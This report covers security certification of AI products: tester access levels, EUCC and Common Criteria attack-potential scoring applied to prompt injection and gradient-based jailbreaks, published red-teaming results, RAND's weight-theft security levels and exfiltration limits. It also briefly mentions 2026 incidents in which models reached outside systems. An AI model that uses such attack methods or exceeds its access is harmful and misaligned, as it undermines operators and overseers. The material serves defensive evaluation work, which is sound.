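Access through the public interface is the most limited kind, and every customer of a commercial product has it. Some attackers don't need an account, because they can write an email or a web page that the assistant later reads. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats black-box access as the most realistic scenario for commercial applications and notes that prompt injection and tool abuse require nothing more. A successful attack through the public interface is hard to dismiss, since almost anybody could repeat it. It is much weaker evidence of security when every attack fails, because testers can't cover all possible inputs and the result depends heavily on which tricks they know. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on the number of requests can leave testers with too few attempts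 for reliable statistics.

The operator's developers and administrators know the system prompt, and former employees may remember it. Outsiders sometimes obtain it by getting the model to repeat it. Testers who have the prompt can check whether the assistant follows each instruction. They can also tell whether the assistant declined a task because of an instruction or because it couldn't do the task, which may look the same from outside. They can't tell how the assistant would respond to text that nobody has tried. A vendor shouldn't rely on the prompt staying secret, because knowledge of it scores 0 points once somebody publishes it.

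A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Some commercial interfaces show customers a few of these token probabilities; otherwise, only insiders and people with the weights can see them. Testers can use them to measure how close a model is to giving a forbidden answer, while the text shows only whether it gave one. Suppose a forbidden answer has a 0.5% chance of appearing each time. A tester who sees only text would record 100 refusals in a row about 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰) and might conclude that the defence is sound, while the probabilities could expose the weakness much sooner. They also help attackers see whether a failed attempt came close. If the real product hides the probabilities, an attack that relies on them does not show what an ordinary customer could do.

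Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Some hosted models can be fine-tuned by customers, or by suppliers adapting them for an industry, and anyone who downloads open weights can fine-tune them. Testers with fine-tuning access can check whether a model's safety training survives further training. Charnock and colleagues consider this access especially valuable for models that users can modify. It is less relevant to a product with fixed weights, because the fine-tuned copy has different weights and is no longer the product being evaluated. Breaking the copy may point to a weakness worth investigating, but the laboratory would still have to break the product itself.

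The vendor's developers, some of its suppliers and an intruder in its code repository can all read the code for the tooling and filters, and if the code is open source, everyone can read it. Testers with this access can list the functions the model may call and check who is allowed to use each one. They can also run a filter on its own and look for inputs it wrongly lets through. Conventional evaluators are used to this work, but it does not establish how the model will use those functions, or whether an input that passes the filter will manipulate the model.

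A few of the model provider's employees have full access to the weights, as does a thief who has copied them, or anyone if the provider publishes them. Testers with this access can observe and change the model's internal calculations. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods uncovered abilities or behaviour that testers had missed when they could see only inputs and outputs. People with the weights can also practise on their own computers, where request limits don't apply and nobody monitors them. But evaluators can't read weights line by line for mistakes, as they can with source code. They can run calculations on the weights, but failing to find a flaw this way does not prove that there isn't one.

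An attacker may have full access to one part of a system and little to another. Someone who downloads the open model behind the network operator's assistant has all the weights, but might know nothing about the operator's system prompt or work-order functions. An administrator at the operator may know both but not have the weights. A laboratory that receives the weights, prompts and tooling therefore has more access than most real attackers, including most insiders.

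### What evaluators know and what attackers must find out

Certification schemes already account for evaluators knowing more than attackers. Article 8 of the European Commission's EUCC regulation requires the applicant to give the laboratory all the information it needs, including source code where necessary, with safeguards against disclosure. Under Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), evaluators at AVA_VAN.5 study this material, then take the role of an attacker with High attack potential and work out what that attacker would need to succeed.

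Hardware evaluators typically have a few months for all their attacks, while a product may have to stay secure for years. Access to design information partly makes up for this shortage of time. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman, 2018) reports that laboratories always test certified hardware with access to all design and implementation information. Without it, evaluators would spend much of their time reconstructing the design and would be more likely to miss a serious weakness.

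ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) sets out more detailed EUCC rules for smart cards. It suggests about three person-months of AVA_VAN.5 testing for a new chip, once the vulnerability analysis is complete. Evaluators don't have to finish every attack in that time. If they recover part of a secret key, they may estimate how long the rest would take, but they must justify the estimate with measurements or analysis, not a lucky success or an expert's intuition.

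The evaluator's own access does not change the score. ENISA states that information keeps its classification when a vendor shares it with an authorised laboratory or certification body. If only a few people at an AI vendor can reach the weights, the weights would still count as "critical" knowledge after the laboratory had used them. An attack does not receive the points for critical knowledge just because the evaluators had access to the weights. They have to check whether an outsider could have found the same attack through the public interface, and if so, they do not award those points.

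The EUCC regulation mentions source code but not weights. A laboratory could still argue that it needs the weights, because they determine much of what the product does and the applicant must supply "all information necessary". The applicant may also "otherwise make available" that information, which seems to allow testing on the vendor's premises.

### Open samples, the nearest precedent for weights

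Smart-card evaluators sometimes receive copies of a product that ordinary customers cannot buy. ENISA calls these "open samples". The evaluator can run any test software on an open sample of a chip and may be able to switch off some of the protections. The developer leaves the chip hardware unchanged, because results from altered hardware might not apply to the real product. A related device, the "sample with known secrets", contains a key or PIN that the evaluator already knows, so the evaluator can see immediately whether an attack has recovered part of it.

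AI laboratories could use similar copies. An open sample of the network operator's assistant might have the same weights as the product but let testers switch off the filters or run calculations directly on the weights. A sample with known secrets might contain invented maintenance records, which testers would recognise at once if the assistant leaked them.

The evaluator must explain in advance which attack the open sample is for. ENISA considers routine requests, made without a possible attack in mind, bad practice and says the parties should decline them. Once the evaluator has found a weakness, they score the attack twice, once for an attacker who has no open sample and once for an attacker who obtains one. The second score includes extra points for how difficult it would be to obtain the sample. The lower total normally counts.

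The next table shows this for a hypothetical attack on a smart card. ENISA's rules separate developing an attack from repeating it on another card, and their point values differ from those in the general Common Criteria method.

| Part of the attack | Without an open sample | With an open sample |
|---|---|---|
| Time to develop it | More than a month: 5 | Less than a month: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Expert: 5 |
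| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 2 | Restricted: 2 |
| Cards used | 30 to 99: 2 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 3 |
| Obtaining the open sample | Not needed | Sensitive: 5 |
| Repeating the attack on another card | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **27** | **28** |

The attack scores 27, the lower of the two totals. On the smart-card scale, resistance to High attack potential starts at 31, so this card would pass AVA_VAN.4 but fail AVA_VAN.5. The open sample saved the evaluator both time and cards without making the product look weaker than it is. ENISA expects the two totals to be close and requires further analysis when they are not.

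As an exception, the evaluator discards the score that used the open sample and treats the attack as impractical if the attack would be impractical without an open sample, attackers cannot freely obtain one, and the developer formally declares that users cannot reach the relevant function on real cards. An AI vendor might want to use this exception, since it could declare that no customer can reach the weights. The vendor would find it harder to defend the claim that an attack is impractical without the weights, because attackers can practise on other models.

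ENISA also has a rule for "sibling products", which anyone may be able to obtain and which share important features with the certified product but have fewer protections or more functions. If attackers could learn on the sibling product, the evaluator has to lower the points for obtaining an open sample. When anyone can buy the sibling but few people know that it would serve the purpose, ENISA sets the rating at "restricted", which adds 2 points.

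A closed commercial model may belong to the same family as an open-weight one. If an attack developed on the open model also works on the closed model, the attacker doesn't need the closed weights. A laboratory should therefore look for similar public models before it awards points for secrecy. How often attacks carry over will vary between models, so the laboratory would have to test this.

The smart-card rules also assume that a developer can count its open samples and lock them away. But weights are files, so a thief can copy them without removing the original, and the vendor cannot recall them once they have been published. Version 2 of the rules applies from 16 December 2025, according to ENISA's web page *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024). The rules cover only smart cards and similar devices, so a scheme for AI would have to adopt its own version.

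### An attack that needs the weights

Suppose a laboratory uses gradients to develop an attack on the network operator's assistant. A gradient shows how small changes to a model's input would affect its output, and calculating one exactly requires the weights. The table gives the attack's score under the general Common Criteria points, first if the weights are secret and then if they are published. The attack is invented and the points are illustrative.

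| Factor | Secret weights | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time: one month | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise: one expert | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product: the weights | 11 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity: easy | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment: specialised | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **26** | **15** |
| **Highest level the product can pass** | **AVA_VAN.5** | **AVA_VAN.3** |

With secret weights, the attack scores above the AVA_VAN.5 minimum of 25. If the provider publishes the weights, the score falls to 15 and the product fails AVA_VAN.4, where the minimum is 20, even though the model is unchanged. The product would still qualify for the EU label "high", which starts at AVA_VAN.3, so buyers who looked only at the label would not notice the difference.

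The score of 26 also depends on how well the vendor guards the weights. If a whole engineering team can load them, rather than a few named people, the weights are only "sensitive" and the total falls to 22, which is enough for AVA_VAN.4 but not AVA_VAN.5. If the vendor supplies the weights to other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, they are "restricted" and the total falls to 18. An evaluator shouldn't accept the vendor's word for the classification. ENISA's smart-card rules require a site audit to confirm that sensitive and critical information is protected, and weights would need at least as much scrutiny.

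Even a total of 15 may be too high once the weights are public. The smart-card rules class a high-end graphics card as standard equipment and set the boundary with specialised equipment at a purchase price of €10,000. A small model might run on one such card. If an evaluator applied that boundary, equipment would score 0 instead of 4 and the total would fall to 11, so the product would fail AVA_VAN.3 and lose the "high" label. The 4 points would be more plausible for a large model that needs many cards.

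The easiest successful attack determines the rating, so keeping the weights secret can support a high rating only if the product also withstands attacks through its public interface. Suppose an expert finds a successful prompt injection in a week, using an ordinary computer, public information and easy access. That attack scores 8 points (1 for time, 6 for expertise and 1 for access), too few for any AVA_VAN level, and the 26-point attack becomes irrelevant. For current assistants that read untrusted text, withstanding such attacks is probably harder than keeping the weights secret.

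### Experiments with different kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the source of much of the argument for deeper access. It argued that auditors need more than a model's inputs and outputs. Charnock and colleagues cite it for the finding that black-box methods are unreliable for detecting jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours that somebody has built into a model). Casper, Ezell and colleagues reviewed research on models that are now old, so their paper is a better guide to how the debate began than to today's products.

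*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks through a model's inputs with attacks that change its weights or internal calculations. The success rate of the tampering attacks helped to predict the success of new input attacks, and the estimates were usually conservative. This is useful for certification because it suggests that tests with access to a model's internals can help to reveal its vulnerability to input attacks nobody has invented yet. Leading methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model were also undone within 16 steps of fine-tuning. But the study tested whether someone could bring out abilities that a developer had tried to suppress, so it doesn't show whether the same relationship holds for prompt injection against a complete product.

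*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. The methods included gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original developers had mostly reported rates close to zero.

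This gap is a serious warning about any defence that only its own developers have tested. The results also depend on more than access to the weights, since random search and human testers don't need gradients, and knowledge of a published defence scores 0 points. A laboratory that tried only a fixed list of old attacks could therefore greatly overrate a product, even if it had every internal file. However, the researchers could make many attempts without a security team trying to stop them, so 90% is not an estimate of how often attacks succeed against a monitored product.

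Large public contests provide evidence about attackers with very little access. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes a contest in which participants attacked 22 AI agents across 44 scenarios. They made 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 (about 3.3%) caused an agent to violate a policy. Yet for most of the behaviours tested, nearly all the agents failed within 10 to 100 attempts. A low average success rate can therefore conceal a weakness that a patient outsider will find. Successful attacks also often worked on other models, which supports a rule about sibling products.

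The agents in the contest date from 2025, and newer ones may well resist more attempts. The participants enjoyed breaking models and hoped to win prizes, so they were probably more skilled than typical customers, which is an advantage when certifying systems against skilled attackers.

### Whether white-box tests exaggerate the threat

Vendors can reasonably object that white-box tests exaggerate the danger. Few people have a closed model's weights, and a laboratory can spend weeks on an elaborate attack that no outsider could carry out. If it reports a 90% success rate without explaining what access it had, customers will think the product is much weaker than it is. The laboratory may also neglect simple attacks, as the evaluators of the PIN-entry device did when they missed the paperclip. Allahbakhsh and colleagues similarly require a feasible path for the assumed attacker before a tester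 can claim a penetration.

The opposite objection is that black-box tests make products look safer than they are. Real attackers can work for years, share their discoveries and practise on similar models, while testers often have very little time. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had only a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that testers can find obvious vulnerabilities in a week but rarely have time to design new methods or repeat failed tests. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. The Claude evaluations mostly measured what the models could do rather than how well a product resisted attack, but a shortage of time would limit both kinds of test.

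The objection to white-box testing is strongest when an attack succeeds, because the success may depend on access that no real attacker has. Certification largely answers this objection by scoring the access that an attack needs. It has no similar remedy when every attack in a black-box test fails, which is when the objection to black-box testing is strongest. The testers may not have had enough time or information to find a working attack, and evaluators cannot score an attack they never discovered.

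Laboratories should have full access while they search for weaknesses. When they find one, they should try to exploit it again with only the access the assumed attacker would have, and report both results. Smart-card evaluators already do much the same. According to Yuce and colleagues, they use special test software to locate a weakness in the chip, then build a demonstration against the real product's software. If the second attempt fails, the laboratory should still score the attack, based on an estimate of what an attacker would need to make up for the missing access.

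Failed white-box attacks can make a model look more secure than it is, because a defence may happen to make gradients useless while leaving the model easy to manipulate with ordinary language. The laboratory should combine attacks that use the weights with random search and skilled human testers. It should also report which methods it tried, because the term "white-box" describes the testers' access and doesn't indicate how thorough or inventive they were.

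### Secure access for testers

AI developers have good reasons to limit access. Weights may be a company's most valuable asset, and a leak would permanently weaken every product that depends on their secrecy. Charnock and colleagues identify other risks. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and notes on how to bypass a filter would be useful to criminals. A dishonest tester could misuse a version of the model without safeguards. Testers who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

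*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access to model internals as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. Its examples of deeper access include tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models by the government institutes CAISI and UK AISI. A certification scheme couldn't let each developer decide how much access to give, because certificates based on different levels of access would not be comparable.

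The most practical solution is probably for testers to use the weights where the developer keeps them. The developer can provide an interface to its own servers through which testers request gradients, internal values or fine-tuning runs, or testers can work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Smart-card evaluation has a precedent in ENISA's "critical+" category, which covers information that only a few individuals know. Evaluators can usually review this information only on the developer's premises, and the developer must consult the certification body before sharing it with any outside organisation.

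Charnock and colleagues also recommend accounts that close automatically, access limited to what each tester needs, records of every file opened, and non-disclosure agreements. More advanced tools include secure enclaves, which let testers run calculations without seeing the protected data. These tools still need to become more efficient for very large models, and some require all parties to be online at once.

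ENISA's conditions for EUCC work at level "high" already include protecting confidential information, which gives AI vendors a starting point. But the scheme also requires the laboratory, the certification body and the applicant to keep the relevant documentation for five years after a certificate expires. If that included the weights, a laboratory might have to store a copy for ten years, which would create the risk the developer wants to avoid. The scheme could instead let the developer keep the weights while the laboratory keeps a digital fingerprint, a short code that would reveal any later change to the files.

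Testing on the developer's servers protects against leaks but could make the laboratory less independent. The developer might watch the tests and adjust the product, or connect the testers to a different version by mistake. A digital fingerprint would help here too, if the laboratory could calculate it itself from the weights in use. The laboratory should also keep its own record of the tests and control when the developer sees the tests.

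Many vendors cannot offer access to weights because their products use another company's model. Under the EUCC, when a product is built on a certified component, the laboratory that evaluated the component must share the relevant information with the laboratory that evaluates the finished product. A model provider could similarly open its weights to one laboratory, which would pass on the findings that other laboratories need, so the provider would not have to open its weights to a new laboratory for every product. For now, the vendor of the network operator's assistant would have to negotiate access with the model provider or accept a test that cannot imitate an attacker who has the weights.

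## Penetration testing of the infrastructure that holds the model

An attacker who wants a closed model's weights can break into the company that stores them instead of attacking the model itself. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in, and only five are specific to AI. Conventional penetration testers already know how to look for many of the others, so their experience is more useful here than in testing any other part of an AI system.

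### What the testers examine

Testers look for routes to the weights and to the systems that control the model. The main places to search are:

| Part | What testers try to establish | What a failure could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software | Whether a request can make the server run the sender's code or reveal another customer's data | Control of a program that has the weights in memory |
| Model registry, the store from which servers fetch approved models | Who can download a model or replace it | Theft, or delivery of an altered model to every server |
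| Training cluster | Whether one user or job can reach another's files | Theft of unfinished models, or tampering with training |
| Identities and keys | How far somebody could get with a stolen account | Theft that looks like an employee's normal work |
| Build pipeline, which turns source code into running software | Whether one person can insert code without approval | An attack that arrives with a routine update |
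| Suppliers | Which outside companies have keys, copies or remote access | A way around the company's own defences |

The boundary of the test matters, as it does for a target of evaluation. RAND's list includes extra copies of the weights with weaker protection, such as one that a researcher made for an experiment and forgot. Even skilled testers would miss such a copy if they tested only the main store. The breach of the password manager LastPass began outside the company's infrastructure, on an employee's personal computer. The attackers exploited a flaw in a media program that had been patched more than two years earlier.

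A developer's suppliers can also give attackers a route to its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to models. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider alerted Anthropic in April 2026. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, but a test limited to Anthropic's core network could easily have missed the route.

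If the network operator's assistant runs on an open-weight model, theft hardly matters, since anyone can download the same file. The operator still has to prevent an intruder from replacing its copy with an altered one, so its testers should concentrate on who can write to the registry.

### Flaws in the software that runs models

Three vulnerabilities from 2025 show what testers might find in this layer:

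- **Container escape.** The security company Wiz reported a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers (isolated packages of software) access to graphics processors. A customer who could run a malicious container on a shared machine could take over the whole machine, including other customers' data and models.
- **Remote takeover.** Wiz also found a chain of flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, a program that serves models to users. Together they could give an outsider without an account control of the server.
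- **Unsafe deserialisation.** In vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, an optional component rebuilt program objects from network data without adequate checks. An attacker who could reach it over the network could run code on the server.

The developers released patches for all of them. These are familiar kinds of flaw, and evaluators should now find them even with the search of public sources required at AVA_VAN.1, if the serving software is inside the target of evaluation. The vLLM flaw affected only installations that used the optional component, so a certificate for a configuration without it would not cover a customer who later switched it on.

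### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report contains the first graded scale made for the theft of model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, mostly from government, the security industry and AI companies. They defined five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), and estimated how feasible each of the 38 attacks was for each class. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

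| Level | Attackers it should thwart | Examples of measures | Security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control, multi-factor login, regular updates | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept only on servers; encryption in transit | External reviews; rewards for people who report flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage; interfaces that make copying hard; two independent security layers | Continuous penetration testing; an elite external team with access to design and code |
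| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output; four layers | Attempts to extract the weights; testers with experience of intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; formal verification of key hardware; eight layers | Active search for flaws that nobody has reported |

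The step from SL2 to SL3 is probably the most demanding for an ordinary technology company, because the company must also defend against insiders, which means restricting its own staff. Some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". It also describes its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company that implements every SL4 measure has therefore followed expert advice, but a failed attempt to steal its weights would be stronger evidence that they are secure.

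The scale covers only the theft or imitation of weights. RAND excludes poisoned training data, and it excludes prompt injection unless the injection makes the system run code. A provider could therefore meet SL4 and still sell the network operator an assistant that obeys instructions planted in a maintenance record.

### Standards and company statements since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025, has gone furthest in work on the fifth level. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and it published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026. The standard addresses an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the operation with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

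The draft adds requirements to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, and focuses on those that take years to prepare. The company would keep its weights in "weight enclaves", isolated zones inside a network with no outside connection. Only signed and tested code could run there, a physical limit would restrict how much data could leave, and two authorised people would have to be present in the surrounding secure area at all times. The enclaves could not have ordinary interactive coding tools, and many researchers would find working without them a heavy burden.

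Version 0.1 is far from a certification scheme. For the secure buildings, the draft borrows US rules for handling intelligence material, but it lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager act as the accreditation authority. The EUCC prohibits self-assessment, and outsiders could trust an SL5 claim only if an independent body had that role.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the scale to the know-how behind AI models, with 44 attacks and five matching levels. Some of this knowledge fits into a short conversation, so controls on large file transfers would do little to protect it. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which compares AI data centres with older supercomputing centres and looks for gaps in their security. The draft offers basic recommendations but has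 no levels that a company could claim to meet. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, connects the draft to the US government's call for standards for high-security AI data centres.

Developers usually describe their security in their own terms. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, compares the policies of 12 companies and lists the security of model weights as an element they share. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that its "ASL-3" measures protect weights against non-state attackers. These measures include limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for sensitive actions. The closest RAND level is SL3, but the match is approximate because SL3 also requires protection from insiders.

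In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's 2026 safety policy, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the company later extended the policy to cover insider threats. He says the policy also recommends RAND's SL4 for the industry, with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive, though this does not imply that Anthropic has reached SL4 itself.

More capable models may also outdate RAND's classes. RAND judged eight of its 38 attacks likely to be infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI states that its model Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If criminals gained access to such a model, some of those eight attacks might become feasible for them, and a company that had planned for SL3 would be less safe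 than the 2024 estimates suggest.

### How RAND's scale differs from attack potential

An SL describes an organisation's defences, while attack potential scores a particular attack on a particular product. A laboratory cannot convert one into the other, and the two scales also use different criteria for an attacker's strength.

Passing AVA_VAN.5, the highest Common Criteria grade, is no evidence that a product would survive the kind of operation SL5 is meant to stop. Suppose experts from two fields need seven months to break a product, using public information, unlimited access and ordinary computers. The attack scores 27 points (19 for time and 8 for expertise), which is above the minimum of 25, so the product can still pass. An OC5 attacker has far more people, money and time than those experts.

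Attack potential also includes the effort of developing an attack. RAND warns that this kind of estimate is misleading when the attacker is a state, because states stockpile tools and undisclosed flaws in advance and use them many times. An attack that would take a newcomer half a year might take an intelligence service an afternoon. ENISA's smart-card rules score developing an attack separately from repeating it, so they would handle this better than the general method if the evaluator also reported the repetition score alone.

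RAND's feasibility scores take account of whether an attacker would be willing to accept the cost and risk, which the Common Criteria's points leave out. But the scores rest on expert opinion about an average technology company, so they cannot show that a particular company has left a server open. A buyer would want both an organisational level for the place where the provider keeps the weights and an AVA_VAN level for the product that uses them.

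### Certifying a product on top of certified hardware

Composite evaluation is the closest the EUCC comes to joining the two. The European Commission defines a composite product as one that depends on the security functions of an underlying product that already has an EUCC certificate, and that a laboratory evaluates together with that product. A typical example is a payment application on a certified chip. The laboratory evaluating the application can build on the chip's evaluation and concentrate on the application and how it uses the chip. The two laboratories share the relevant information, and so do the two certification bodies.

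An AI provider might try to build a claim about its weights in the same way. A certified hardware security module could hold the key that encrypts the stored weights. A processor with confidential computing, which isolates data in use from the rest of the machine, could then prove cryptographically which code it was running, receive the key and decrypt the weights in protected memory. The evaluators would check each handover, including whether the provider's software used the module as its manual requires, because misusing a certified library can create a vulnerability, as the Minerva flaw showed.

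The first half of this chain is fairly strong, because a thief who copied the encrypted file would still need the key, and hardware modules are good at protecting keys. But the module can't protect the weights once another machine has decrypted them, which that machine must do to run the model.

The second half is weaker. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the threat models for commercial AI processors exclude physical attacks. In NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area of the separate main processor, so the evaluation would have to cover both. Current designs also do not stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to export data. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in a research design that leaves the main processor out of the trusted part, but to get such chips, companies would have to influence chip makers years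 in advance.

Composite certification might fail on formal requirements before it fails on technical ones. An underlying product needs an EUCC certificate, so a processor or module with only a FIPS 140-3 validation would not qualify. If the certified processor's security target assumed that nobody could touch the hardware, the composite product would have to keep that assumption, which would be false at a cloud provider whose technicians handle the hardware every day.

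With suitable certified parts, a composite certificate could probably support the claim that someone who copies the provider's disks cannot read the weights, and it might support the claim that a compromised operating system cannot read them during use. It could not support the claim that nobody can steal the weights, because an attacker might use the model's answers to build an imitation or bribe the people who approve the code. RAND recommends developing devices like hardware security modules with an interface built for machine learning. A device that held the weights and returned only answers would be a much better base for a composite evaluation, because the weights would never have to leave it.

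### What developers publish about outside tests

Developers publish a good deal about their defences but very little about attempts to break them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has an appendix on weight security that lists notable controls, but a reader cannot tell from such a list whether a skilled team could get past them.

Most published outside reviews concern other risks. With access to non-public material from Anthropic, METR reviewed the February report's argument that automated research posed very little catastrophic risk, and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. The review is a good precedent because an outsider saw confidential evidence and published an unfavourable verdict. But METR assessed an argument about what models might do, and did not try to break into Anthropic's servers.

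According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review for the company's next report, in August 2026, but did not. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary, highlights the company's admission that its monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. An outside tester would want to start with those gaps. The commentary also notes that two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters. A thief who took the weights could run the model without the filters, so Fable 5 needs as much protection against theft as Mythos 5.

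OpenAI's disclosures are similar. After the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters for tasks that could run code or reach the internet, then checked each workload before restoring it. It also stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet its stronger controls, and promised to recommend controls for the outside organisations that test its models. A company that interrupts its own work in this way is probably serious about security, but the disclosures describe only what OpenAI did to its own systems and include no independent results.

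Outside testers also need oversight, because a third party's misconfigured test environment led to three of the 2026 incidents in which models reached outside systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced plans for an independent review with METR. The review would cover what went wrong in those tests, not whether somebody could steal the weights.

No leading developer appears to have published the results of an independent penetration test of its weight storage. Companies can fairly object that a detailed report would help attackers. Security certification already handles this problem by keeping the laboratory's technical report confidential while the certification body publishes a summary. A developer could publish a similar summary that names the testers and states what access they had, how long they had and whether they reached the weights.

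### Attacks that testers cannot reproduce

RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and RAND lists bribery, extortion and placing an agent among a company's job applicants as possible attacks. No lawful test can reproduce these faithfully, because testers cannot threaten an engineer's family or wait ten years for a recruit to be promoted. A company can test its staff with staged approaches, and RAND includes occasional integrity tests at SL4, but an employee who reports a suspicious offer from a stranger might still give in to blackmail.

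States have other advantages that a test budget cannot buy. They may intercept equipment on its way to the customer, or alter a chip during manufacture. Many of RAND's national security experts said that the public never learned of the vast majority of the advanced state operations they knew about, so testers cannot rely on copying the known cases. A company is in a worse position still if its own country's intelligence service wants the weights, because that service may be able to use the law or the police to get them.

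Testers can instead assume that the recruitment succeeded and measure what the insider could do next, so they don't have to estimate how likely a bribe is. The company gives them a real administrator's account and asks them to get a harmless file as large as the weights out of its systems. If they can do this with one account, the rule requiring two people has failed.

Limits on outgoing data suit this kind of test because they do not depend on anyone's honesty. An insider could send out 2 terabytes of weights, or 16 trillion bits, in about four and a half hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. At 1 megabit per second, the transfer would take 185 days, which gives defenders a real chance to notice. That rate still allows roughly 20,000 words of text a second, so it might suit a model that only answers questions, but not one that produces video. RAND's experts argued heatedly over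 whether such limits work without harming legitimate use.

The limit does not stop an insider from walking out with a disk, or two insiders from approving each other's requests. Searches at the door and stricter vetting reduce those risks, but vetting is harder for testers to check than searches are. Thiergart and colleagues list vetting among their open questions. Private companies lack the powers that governments use for security clearances, and the researchers do not know whether the best private checks would be enough against a state.

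## How long a test result stays valid

A company might pass a test of its limits on outgoing data in spring, then give a new supplier remote access in summer. By autumn, attackers may also have better tools. Product certificates also go out of date as products change and attackers improve. The EUCC has separate procedures for product changes and changes in the threat, so a certificate can be up to date on one and years behind on the other.

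### The rules for a certificate's lifetime

Under the European Commission's EUCC regulation, the certification body decides how long each certificate is valid, taking the product's characteristics into account. The maximum is five years unless the national authority approves more. There is no minimum, so a certification body could already limit an AI product's certificate to one year.

While a certificate is valid, the vendor may sell under it only products "strictly identical" to the certified one. A vendor that wants to change the product and keep the certificate has to use a procedure called assurance continuity. The members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) have their own version. According to the CCRA's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), it is meant to let developers supply assured products promptly and efficiently, which would be impossible if every update needed a complete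 evaluation.

Under the EUCC, the vendor writes an impact analysis report, which describes each change, the evidence it affects and its effect on assurance. The certification body checks the report and decides whether the change is minor or major. If it is minor, the certification body adds a maintenance report and the existing certificate remains valid. If it is major, the laboratory re-evaluates the product, reusing results that still apply, and the certification body may issue a new certificate.

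The regulation originally used "minor" and "major" without defining them. Under the European Commission's amendment of December 2025, a change is minor if it "does not adversely impact" the assurance in the certificate, and major if it "may" have an adverse impact. A change with uncertain effects is therefore major, which matters for AI because the effects of retraining are hard to predict.

*Comments on Draft EUCC Implementing Act* (2025), by Eurosmart, an association of digital security companies, argued that changes that raise assurance should also count as "major". The Commission kept the word "adversely" in the definition. Even so, its examples of major changes include fixing an exploitable vulnerability, and the preamble warns that a bug fix can have unpredictable effects. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one.

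### Four changes to an AI product

ENISA's *Guidelines on assurance continuity* (2025) gives practical scenarios for changes to EUCC products. An earlier guide for smart cards, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity* (2024), has worked examples that suggest, though only by analogy, how evaluators might treat changes to the network operator's AI assistant. That guide also warns that no fixed method can separate minor changes from major ones.

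| Change to the assistant | Closest smart-card example | Probable classification |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | A chip with a new physical layout: major, full testing | Major |
| Edited system prompt | Changed manual: minor if functional, major if it alters a mandatory security recommendation | Depends on the edit and on new tests |
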